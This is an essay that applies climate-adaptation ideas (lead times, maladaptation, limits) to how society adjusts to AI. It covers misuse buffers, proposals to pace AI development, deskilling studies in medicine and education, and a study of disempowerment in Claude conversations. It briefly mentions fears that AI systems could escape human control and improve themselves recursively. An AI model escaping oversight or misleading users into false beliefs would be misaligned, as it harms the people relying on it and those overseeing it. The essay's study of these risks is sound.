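The failure date is also in dispute. The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* reports that government officials have told the *Financial Times* the barrier will need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. With the same lead time, London would have to decide between 2020 and 2030 at the latest, so it may already be late. The agency could still try to build faster or make the old barrier last longer, for instance by raising other defences, but each year of delay rules out some of the slower options.

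The method suits the Thames because one agency is in charge and everyone agrees that London should be protected from flooding. *Reconceptualising adaptation to climate change as part of pathways of change* criticizes planners for using pathways mostly where decision-makers are clear and goals are unambiguous. Delegation to AI has neither clear decision-makers nor unambiguous goals, so the rule can apply to only one narrow goal at a time.

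### How much time AI leaves

Applying the rule requires identifying a protective measure that will fail and estimating when. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, does both for one danger, the use of AI by criminals and terrorists.

At first, only a few companies can afford to build a model with a new and dangerous ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, so they can restrict access to it. Falling costs then bring such models within reach of many more people, as Bernardi and colleagues argue. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

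Toner calls the interval between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During the buffer, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by, for example, stockpiling protective equipment against a pandemic or helping water and power companies improve their security. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, and if it lasts two years, it will end in 2027.

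Suppose a dangerous hacking ability first appears in December 2026 and the buffer lasts two years. Restricting access then stops working in December 2028, and a law must have made essential services more secure by that date. The European Union's AI Act gives an idea of how long this could take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Under the law as adopted, most of its rules would apply from August 2026, a little over five years after the proposal. If the new law took about five years, legislators would have had to start in December 2023, three years before the ability existed.

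Both numbers are rough, so the table shows how much depends on each. It counts the time to failure from 2026 for the Thames and from December 2026 for the law.

| Assumption | Latest decision on the Thames | Latest start for the law |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 2040 | December 2023 |
| Half the time to failure | 2018 | December 2022 |
| Twice the time to failure | 2084 | December 2025 |
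| Half the lead time | 2055 | June 2026 |
| Twice the lead time | 2010 | December 2018 |

On the Thames, a more favourable value for either number leaves decades to spare. The date for the law has already passed, and neither doubling the buffer nor halving the time it takes to legislate would alone change that. Doing both would move the date to June 2028.

Some laws take much less than five years. California's SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect in January 2026, a year after a state senator introduced it. With a lead time of 12 months, legislators could wait until December 2027 to start. But SB 53 mostly requires a few rich companies to produce documents. Getting thousands of hospitals and waterworks to replace their old software would probably take longer, even if the law passed quickly.

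Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Companies can delay the release of openly available models, so that the buffer ends later, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts earlier. In the example, only forecasting could have helped legislators in 2023, but they would have had to act on a prediction, which is politically harder than responding to an attack.

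Retraining a profession is also hard because the work keeps changing during the training. After medical school, an American radiologist trains for about another five years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, measures progress by how long a person would need for the software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold over five years of training. It would grow about 20-fold if it doubled every 14 months, and more than 100,000-fold if it doubled every three and a half months.

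Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, and skill at software is weak evidence of skill at reading scans. Still, faster growth is a real possibility. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A student who starts a five-year course now can't know which parts of the job will still need a person when the course ends. Short courses that people can repeat would be easier to time, though they may not be enough for a job like radiology.

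### Who sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, since a better model changes nothing in a hospital that does not use it. They expect adoption to be slow because organisations have to rearrange their work, staff have to learn new habits, and regulators and managers want proof of safety in areas where mistakes can kill. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too. In a follow-up later in 2025, they stressed that "normal" does not mean that AI's effects will be trivial or predictable.

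If they are right, the failure date for many kinds of delegation is far away. A radiology department that is 20 years from handing over most of its reading of scans to AI could start training extra staff as late as 2041 and still have them in time.

Cars are an encouraging precedent. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths rose as cars spread but began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But this adjustment took more than half a century, and many people died in the meantime. According to the same article, AI will probably be harder to adjust to because it spreads faster and into more areas of life.

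Others think the brakes that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are already failing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that within four years AI systems went from hardly managing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies. At Anthropic the share had passed 80 per cent by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

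The speed at which AI companies adopt AI is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals and courts will, since AI companies know the technology best and few rules stop them from using it on their own code. But their adoption matters more than most, because AI that helps with AI research can bring the next model sooner.

Axios describes the companies as in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all would do better by cooperating. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors, and it can gain by pressing ahead if its rival slows down. Each therefore has a reason to race whatever the other does, even if both would prefer a slower pace. As Kulveit and colleagues argue, competition can put similar pressure on firms that use AI, but most of the evidence of this pressure here concerns firms that develop it.

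Narayanan and Kapoor's case seems strongest for delegation by large, regulated institutions and weakest for misuse, since criminal gangs don't need a regulator's approval. Slow institutions also have drawbacks as well as benefits. A ministry that takes ten years to adopt AI may take just as long to write rules for it, and by then its citizens, suppliers and lobbyists will have adopted AI.

### Proposals to buy time

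In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. The letter had 1,224 signatures when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to Axios, Sam Altman of OpenAI also said on a podcast that year that companies might have to slow development to allow "enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities.

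The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, so it does not postpone any failure date. If governments act on it, however, they could impose a slowdown more quickly when they need one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very capable AI, objected that the letter plays down the danger. He thinks security measures and oversight would be futile against machines that can make themselves far more intelligent than people. Toner has a related reservation about adaptation buffers, which she intends for misuse by people. She is much less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

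*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legislation that would include a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

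The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these steps would buy. The results appear in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

- A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.
- A wait of 14 days would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks.
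- The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this.

The training delay slows progress so little because the company's research continues in the meantime. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model, but researchers can still use the previous one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that this older model is only slightly worse. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These estimates don't independently support Lifland's, because they use the same group's model. Lifland warns that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain.

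These amounts of time are small for society's adjustment. Five more months would move the latest start for the law in the earlier example from December 2023 to May 2024. Amodei hopes pacing could bring an "extra year or two", though Gould and Bostock doubt his proposals would deliver it. Even two years would move the latest start only to December 2025. A delay before a capability appears also postpones both the start and the end of its buffer, so it gives no extra time to a government that waits for the capability before acting.

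StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause "very substantial." Amodei writes that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for six weeks can therefore lose much of its lead. Six weeks can still be too short for a legislature to do anything useful, though it can be long enough for some kinds of work. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

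Some critics want far more. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, above all with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, even while trying to set an example of caution. Many American companies and policymakers worry instead that slowing down alone would let China take the lead.

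If Amodei is right about the size of that lead, the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most before Chinese companies caught up. The years that Lifland wants would require an agreement, which would itself take time to prepare. Governments would need ways to check that other countries were complying, and the signatories of the July letter wrote that the world lacks the tools for pacing AI. Developing those tools now would not slow AI, but each year of preparation it saved later would give governments another year to decide.

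## Maladaptation: responses that increase the risk

More time to decide helps little if people use it for responses that increase the risk. In 2022, the IPCC reported more evidence of such responses to climate change than it had in 2014.

Maladaptation makes matters worse, which distinguishes it from a response that merely fails. If a village drills deep wells that drain the groundwater under its neighbours' fields, that is maladaptation, because the next drought will hurt more people. If the village instead plants a drought-tolerant crop and pests eat it, it loses seed and a season's work, but the next drought will be about as dangerous as the last. Barnett and O'Neill (2010), in *Maladaptation*, define the term as action that is intended to reduce vulnerability to climate change but harms other systems, sectors or social groups, or makes them more vulnerable. The IPCC's definition also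 covers harm to the people who responded.

Barnett and O'Neill describe five routes to maladaptation and illustrate them with Melbourne. After about a decade of low rainfall, the state government announced in 2007 that it would build a desalination plant and a pipeline from another river basin, at a combined cost of at least A$4.25 billion. Barnett and O'Neill compare these projects with what else the city could have done:

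- The response adds to greenhouse gas emissions. Running the plant would emit more than 900,000 tonnes a year. Its supporters promised new renewable energy to match, but the city could have used that energy to replace existing coal power.
- It falls hardest on the most vulnerable. Water prices would rise by about 11 per cent a year until 2013, and poorer households spend more of their income on water.
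- It costs much more than the alternatives. Treated wastewater could have supplied 42 per cent more water than both projects together, at 60 per cent of the cost.
- It gives people less reason to adapt. Households had begun to take shorter showers and install rainwater tanks, and might stop if the government took over the problem.
- It creates path dependency by tying up money and institutions in large works.

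High cost seems the weakest of the five routes to maladaptation, because the others increase risk more directly. A city that overpays for water becomes more vulnerable only if it later lacks that money for something it needs. All five are easier to see afterwards, and Schipper, in another article called *Maladaptation* (2020), warns that nobody can identify maladaptation in advance with certainty.

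### Building behind a levee

A levee, an earth bank that keeps a river off low ground, can work for years and still increase the risk. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that levees encourage people to settle on flood plains.

Suppose a river floods a town of 1,000 houses once every 20 years on average and does $100,000 of damage to each house. The average loss is $5 million a year. The town then builds a levee that only a once-in-100-years flood can overtop, and the average loss falls to $1 million a year.

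The levee makes the land look safe, so banks lend on it and developers build more houses. Once there are 5,000 houses, the average loss is back to its pre-levee level of $5 million a year. With 6,000, it is $6 million, and a single flood does $600 million of damage instead of $100 million. Residents who have never seen a flood may also be less ready for one.

Leaving becomes more expensive too. At $200,000 a house, the government could have bought out the original town for $200 million. It would now need $1.2 billion, and six times as many households have a reason to demand a higher levee instead.

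New Orleans is a real example. In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006), the planning researcher Raymond Burby describes how federal engineers justified new levees there after a hurricane in 1965. They expected only 21 per cent of the benefits to come from protecting existing property, and the other 79 per cent to come from new development that the levees would make possible. Storm water broke through the defences during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

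People might have built behind the levee anyway, so growth there does not prove that the levee caused it. The new residents also gain homes and jobs. In the imaginary town, 4,000 houses behind the levee would still have a lower average loss than the original 1,000 without one, although the worst flood would cost four times as much. The town could keep most of the benefit by building the levee and forbidding new houses behind it.

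Maladaptation describes what a response does, so a rich city can maladapt for decades without coming near a limit. Corals can also reach a limit when nobody has responded badly. But maladaptation brings a limit nearer when it removes an option. Suppose a town grows because it has built a levee, and the government has $500 million for buyouts. That would have been enough to move the original town but is too little to move the larger one. If the residents can't afford a higher levee either, they have reached a soft limit, partly because of the first levee.

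### Scoring adaptation by its side effects

Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*, argue that few responses are simply good or bad. They use six criteria to place each response on a continuum from maladaptation to successful adaptation. Three of the criteria are the response's effects on ecosystems, its effects on greenhouse gas emissions, and how far it brings about systemic change instead of only tackling one source of risk. The other three are its effects on low-income groups, on women and girls, and on marginalised ethnic groups.

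The researchers started from the same 2,032 articles as the review of constraints and limits, and scored the responses in them on each criterion from 1 (harmful) to 4 (very beneficial), with 2 as neutral. For each of 24 broad options, they averaged the scores across criteria, giving each criterion equal weight and leaving out any with no data. An option that scores 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, with no data on the sixth criterion, gets 10 ÷ 5, or 2.0.

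| Option | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Changing diets and wasting less food | 3.2 | Lower emissions, less pressure on land and better health |
| Social safety nets | 2.8 | Strong evidence of benefits to poor people and women |
| Restoring nature | 2.8 | Healthier ecosystems that store carbon, though some projects overlook Indigenous knowledge |
| Planned retreat from the coast | 2.2 | Some programmes leave marginalised groups worse off |
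| Adjusting buildings on the coast | 1.7 | Mostly small changes, which may help households headed by women less |
| Insurance | 1.4 | Many poor people cannot get it, and those who can often carry on as before |
| Sea walls and other hard coastal defences | 1.0 | High emissions, damage to nearby coasts and priority for wealthy areas |

The 24 options average 2.3, so adaptation in the published cases has done slightly more good than harm by these criteria. Reckien and colleagues say that no option sits at either end of the continuum, which seems inconsistent with the coastal defences score of 1.0, the lowest possible. They do mention better examples, such as flood defences for low-income communities.

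The scores are better evidence of a sea wall's side effects than of whether people should build it, because none of the six criteria measures how well it keeps out the sea. The Thames Barrier could score badly on most of them and still save London from a flood. Averages can also hide serious harm. An option that scored 4 on every system criterion and 1 for every disadvantaged group would get 2.5, above the average for the whole sample. The researchers acknowledge that people in a particular place may reasonably weight the criteria differently.

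A response can move along the continuum as conditions change or new consequences appear. In the levee example, the average loss exceeds its original level when the town builds house number 5,001. Responses can also improve over time. Barnett and O'Neill cite a desalination plant in Santa Barbara, California, which cost US$34 million in 1990 and had stood unused because the rains returned. The city restarted it in 2017 during a long drought, after an expensive rebuild. Melbourne's plant supplied no water until 2017, but the city has drawn on it in several years since. Scores from 2010 would not have reflected the later use of either plant.

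### When the response adds to the hazard

A sea wall can worsen erosion further along the coast, but building one doesn't raise the sea level. People often adjust to AI by using more AI, so their response can itself be part of the hazard. For example, an employer who receives thousands of job applications written with AI may use another AI system to sort them. If the risk is that people hand too many decisions to AI, the employer adds to it by handing over another.

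The nearest climate parallel is an air conditioner that runs on coal power, which Barnett and O'Neill place under their first route to maladaptation. But one household's air conditioner has no measurable effect on the climate, whereas an employer who leaves hiring to AI directly changes who makes the hiring decisions in that firm.

Whether a response is part of the hazard depends on which risk people are trying to reduce. A bank that uses AI to detect AI-written scams protects its customers from theft, and its response is not part of that hazard. But the same system may increase the risk that nobody at the bank can judge a suspicious payment without AI. Both risks therefore have to be considered when deciding whether the system is adaptive or maladaptive.

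This overlap could become a loop. In a hypothetical research council, ten assessors each read 100 grant applications a year, which covers all 1,000 that arrive.

1. Researchers begin writing with AI, and the number of applications rises to 4,000. The assessors can still read 1,000, or 25 per cent.
2. The council has an AI system assess every application and leaves its staff the 400 closest calls.
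3. Six assessors leave. Four can handle 400 applications, so the council does not replace the others. The remaining staff no longer practise on ordinary applications.
4. Decisions now take a week instead of six months, so researchers apply more often, and the number rises to 8,000.
5. The supplier withdraws the system. The four assessors can read 400 applications, or 5 per cent.

The council's capacity falls because it employs fewer assessors, even if none of them loses any skill, so a study of individual skill would not detect the decline. If the remaining assessors also get worse from lack of practice, going back becomes harder, and losing a skill that nobody could recover in time might create a hard limit. The council could break the loop early by capping applications, or by keeping all ten assessors and having them read a random sample in full.

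### Do people lose skills they hand over?

Researchers worried about lost practice long before current AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to take over in situations the machine can't handle, but deprives them of the practice they need to do it. Taking over usually requires more skill than normal operation, because something has gone wrong. She also noted that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and warned that the next generation might not have those skills.

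Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). When the pilots flew without automation, their control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people may lose the thinking skills a job requires sooner than the manual ones. That would be a concern for delegation to AI, which mostly takes over thinking.

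The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

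The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent. A trial that compared only those days with AI-free days would show a benefit from AI, although both rates were lower than the 28.4 per cent recorded before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit seen in earlier trials may have come from doctors doing worse without AI. However, the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent could be due to chance.

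The study was observational, and other changes during the same period may have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients examined without AI were slightly younger than before, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, so part of the decline may be unusually good results returning to normal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

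A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
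|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because doctors there were still using AI on other days. But the less experienced doctors were also gaining experience during the roughly two-year trial, which could hide a loss of skill. The uncertainty in the experienced doctors' results is consistent with a fall to roughly 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

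Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline over three years at one Japanese centre, where half the rooms had AI. But a letter about their data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers than those with it, and suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. This is one reading of results from a single hospital, but if it is correct, AI could improve the usual measure of a doctor's performance while making the examination worse at preventing cancer.

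The Polish finding is a reason for caution, but the later studies make a large and lasting loss of skill seem less likely. None of these studies followed doctors who had never worked without AI, so they don't test Bainbridge's warning about the next generation. Okumura and colleagues left out examinations by novices, and every doctor in the Norwegian trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

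### Learning with AI and working without it

Studies of students come closer to that question, since students may never acquire a skill they leave to AI. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, American adults solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some alone. The researchers took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, while the others solved 74 per cent. The AI users also skipped nearly twice as many.

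The comparison was flawed because participants had to solve at least three of the first 12 problems to remain in the study. This was easier with AI, so the AI group may have included more people who were weak at fractions. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before offering any help. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71 against 77 per cent), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

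How people used AI seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. They also received the same pay whether or not they tried hard. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it shows that people can quickly become less willing or able to work alone, but not that they have permanently lost a skill.

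In November 2026, Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March (*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*). Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, and the reviewers caution against applying the findings to schools in general. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. An earlier edition of the review, by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found that AI improved students' performance while they had access to it, but results were mixed when researchers tested them without it.

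Other evidence is more encouraging. The economist David Deming had expected AI to harm learning, but became more optimistic after reading 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counts 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or no effects and ten with negative ones. Of the 14 that had clearly published their plans in advance, nine were positive, almost the same share as among all 75. This makes it less likely that researchers had hidden bad results.

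Deming's studies cover feedback and writing as well as learning, so his count does not show how often students could do more on their own afterwards. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of meta-analyses that pool such studies. All of the meta-analyses favoured AI, and the audit found serious flaws in them.

In schools, the same tool can be adaptive or maladaptive depending on how students use it. Deming describes a Brown University course where students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home exam, although the rules banned AI, and 49 per cent on a supervised final. The exams may have differed in difficulty, but marks for work done at home were a poor measure of what students could do alone. An enforceable ban, which some American districts are attempting, would prevent such misuse but also rule out helpful tutoring.

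### Two responses to a flood of papers

Science already has a problem like the research council's. arXiv is a free online server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It described the limit as a stopgap in response to AI (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, October 2026). Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, November 2026), though they might have risen further without the cap.

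The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence receives a growing number of papers for its large annual conference. Much of the growth comes from interest in the field, but tools that speed up writing probably add to it. The association responded by having an AI system write additional first-stage reviews for the 2026 conference. The system gave no scores, and human reviewers continued to assess the papers.

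Reckien and colleagues' criteria need changing to apply to these cases. The table replaces greenhouse gas emissions with the use of AI, ecosystems with people's ability to work without AI, and the three disadvantaged groups with researchers who have few connections. It also adds a criterion that the original framework lacks, which is whether the response relieves the problem that prompted it. The scores are rough judgements on the same scale from 1 to 4.

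| Criterion | Cap on submissions | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Relief for moderators or reviewers | 2 (submissions kept rising) | 3 (papers get an extra reading) |
| Use of AI | 3 (less reason to mass-produce papers) | 1 (AI now reads what AI helped to write) |
| Ability to work without AI | 3 (moderators stay in practice) | 2 (people still review but may lean on AI) |
| Causes of the flood | 1 (careers still depend on publishing) | 1 (careers still depend on publishing) |
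| Researchers with few connections | 2 (large teams can take turns submitting) | 2 (the system's biases are unclear) |
| Average | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The cap scores slightly better than neutral and the AI reviews slightly worse, but the ranking depends on the weights. If the first criterion counted three times, both would score 2.1. An overwhelmed conference might well weight it that heavily.

Either response could also move along the continuum. If the conference kept its human reviewers and used AI to catch errors they missed, it could make better decisions without becoming dependent on AI. If it instead used AI to manage with fewer reviewers each year, it would follow the research council. The cap could become harmful if it kept out good work while people with many co-authors found ways around it.

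### Skills nobody misses

Some skills are not worth preserving. Few people can still use a slide rule, and engineers are no worse off, because calculators are cheap, reliable and easy to replace. Losing a skill matters more if people need it to check the tool or to manage when the tool fails. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites.

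Using AI against a problem that AI makes worse can also reduce the risk overall. Email filters have used machine learning for decades to block spam, much of it sent by other software. Many people could hardly use email without these filters, and they don't lose any skill they need by no longer deleting spam by hand.

In medicine the balance is harder to judge. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a 2025 analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised doctors' adenoma detection rate by 20 per cent. If that prevents enough cancers, patients may gain even if doctors become somewhat worse at working without it. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths, and that doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps. People notice a failing spam filter within hours, but a missed adenoma may take years to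 become a cancer, and by then a hospital may have few doctors who are used to working without AI.

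## What would show that a limit to adjustment to AI has been reached

A hospital may not find out whether its doctors can manage without AI until the AI fails. Meanwhile, people who fear a loss of control can see signs of it almost anywhere, and others can explain every sign away. Settling the question requires a test that could show a claim about limits to be wrong.

### Sudden breaks and slow losses

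Dow and colleagues suggest looking for a discontinuity, a sudden break in the risk people face or in how they behave. For example, a farmer who has borrowed and replanted through several dry years runs out of ways to keep going, sells the farm and moves to town.

A slow loss of control over AI might show no abrupt change. Suppose a parliamentary committee amends 40 of every 100 bills that an AI system drafts, and the number falls by two each year. After 20 years the committee amends nothing, though no year differed much from the one before. The drafts may have improved, or the members may have stopped reading them.

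A sudden change may be voluntary. If a free AI service starts filling in tax returns and most of a town switches to it in one spring, the number of residents who do their own taxes will fall sharply. Those who switched have not reached a limit if they could go back the following spring but don't want to.

Sometimes a gradual loss becomes obvious only when the AI is gone. If the committee had to draft a bill itself after those 20 years, its members would learn within weeks what they could still do. Withdrawal cases, in which someone removes or restricts an AI system that people rely on, are therefore especially useful evidence.

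### A test in five steps

The definitions of a limit given by Dow and colleagues and by the IPCC imply five steps for checking a claim that someone has reached one. Both definitions were written for climate change, so applying the steps to AI is an inference.

1. Name the actor and the goal. The claim fails if the actor never had the goal, or gave it up while still free to pursue it.
2. Say in advance how much risk is intolerable. The claim fails if someone picked the level after seeing the results, or if the actor readily accepts a higher risk of the same harm elsewhere.
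3. Show that the risk exceeds that level. The claim fails if measurements stay below it. If the risk was just as high before AI took over the work, there may be a limit, but AI did not cause it.
4. List the options and explain why each one failed. The claim fails if the actor had an affordable option that would have worked in time.
5. Remove a constraint and see whether control returns. If it does, the limit was soft. If removing every known constraint changes nothing, the limit looks hard.

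Fixing the level in advance keeps the standard from slipping if people come to want only what they can get. The indicators that Juhola and colleagues propose are one source of such levels, and RAND's counts of who can still decide are one measure of how much control people have left.

Listing the options is the hardest part, because it requires showing that no others exist. Juhola and colleagues describe a limit as hard when no "autonomous or planned" action remains, so the list has to include what people do on their own initiative as well as official programmes. The systematic review of climate research found that researchers rarely do this.

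### Three electricity grids

A hypothetical example shows how the test distinguishes a constraint, a soft limit and a hard limit. In three regional electricity grids, AI systems balance supply and demand. The operators' goal is to take over and prevent a blackout if the AI fails. Before any testing, the regulator declares that more than five blackouts in 100 faults would be intolerable. The operators of each grid then run 100 simulated faults with the AI switched off, and repeat the exercise for each remedy separately.

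| Blackouts in 100 simulated faults | Northern grid | Central grid | Southern grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| With present staff and equipment | 4 | 30 | 70 |
| After training more operators | 3 | 4 | 69 |
| After installing better alarms | 4 | 29 | 70 |
| After slowing down the AI-run devices | 4 | 31 | 72 |
| Verdict | Constraint | Soft limit | Hard limit |

The northern grid pays a lot of overtime to keep enough trained people on duty, but it meets its goal. The central grid let most of its operators go and cannot borrow any from its neighbours. Its budget does not cover the year of training a new operator needs. Better alarms hardly help, because there are too few people to answer them. When a grant pays for the training, blackouts fall to four.

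In the south, millions of batteries and heaters respond to one another so fast that a fault spreads in half a second. Even a well-trained person needs several seconds to read an alarm and act. Slowing the devices down leaves the grid unable to follow sudden changes in the wind, so none of the listed options works.

The verdict on the southern region holds only if the list is complete. If an engineer found that large flywheels could stretch the half second to 20 seconds, the limit would turn out to be soft. The verdict also depends on whether the goal is to keep the lights on or to keep operators able to run the grid. A second, independent AI system on standby could achieve only the first.

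A limit can also appear to have been reached by chance. If the true rate of blackouts were five per cent, 100 simulated faults would produce seven or more blackouts about 23 per cent of the time. Seven blackouts would therefore be a reason to run more drills before announcing a limit.

### Conversations with Claude

Nobody has run a test like this on a whole society, but there are records of how people use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when the paper appeared. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

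The researchers looked for *situational disempowerment*, which they define as the extent to which a person believes something false, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. Someone who asks Claude what to say to a partner and sends the answer word for word may be acting on their own values or on Claude's. The researchers could seldom tell which from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

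A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of the human ratings they were checked against. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of moderate would pass even if the human had chosen severe.

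Among severe risks, the most common was that of forming false beliefs, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs of actual harm were less common. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018 per cent, or about one in 5,600. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude.

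About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

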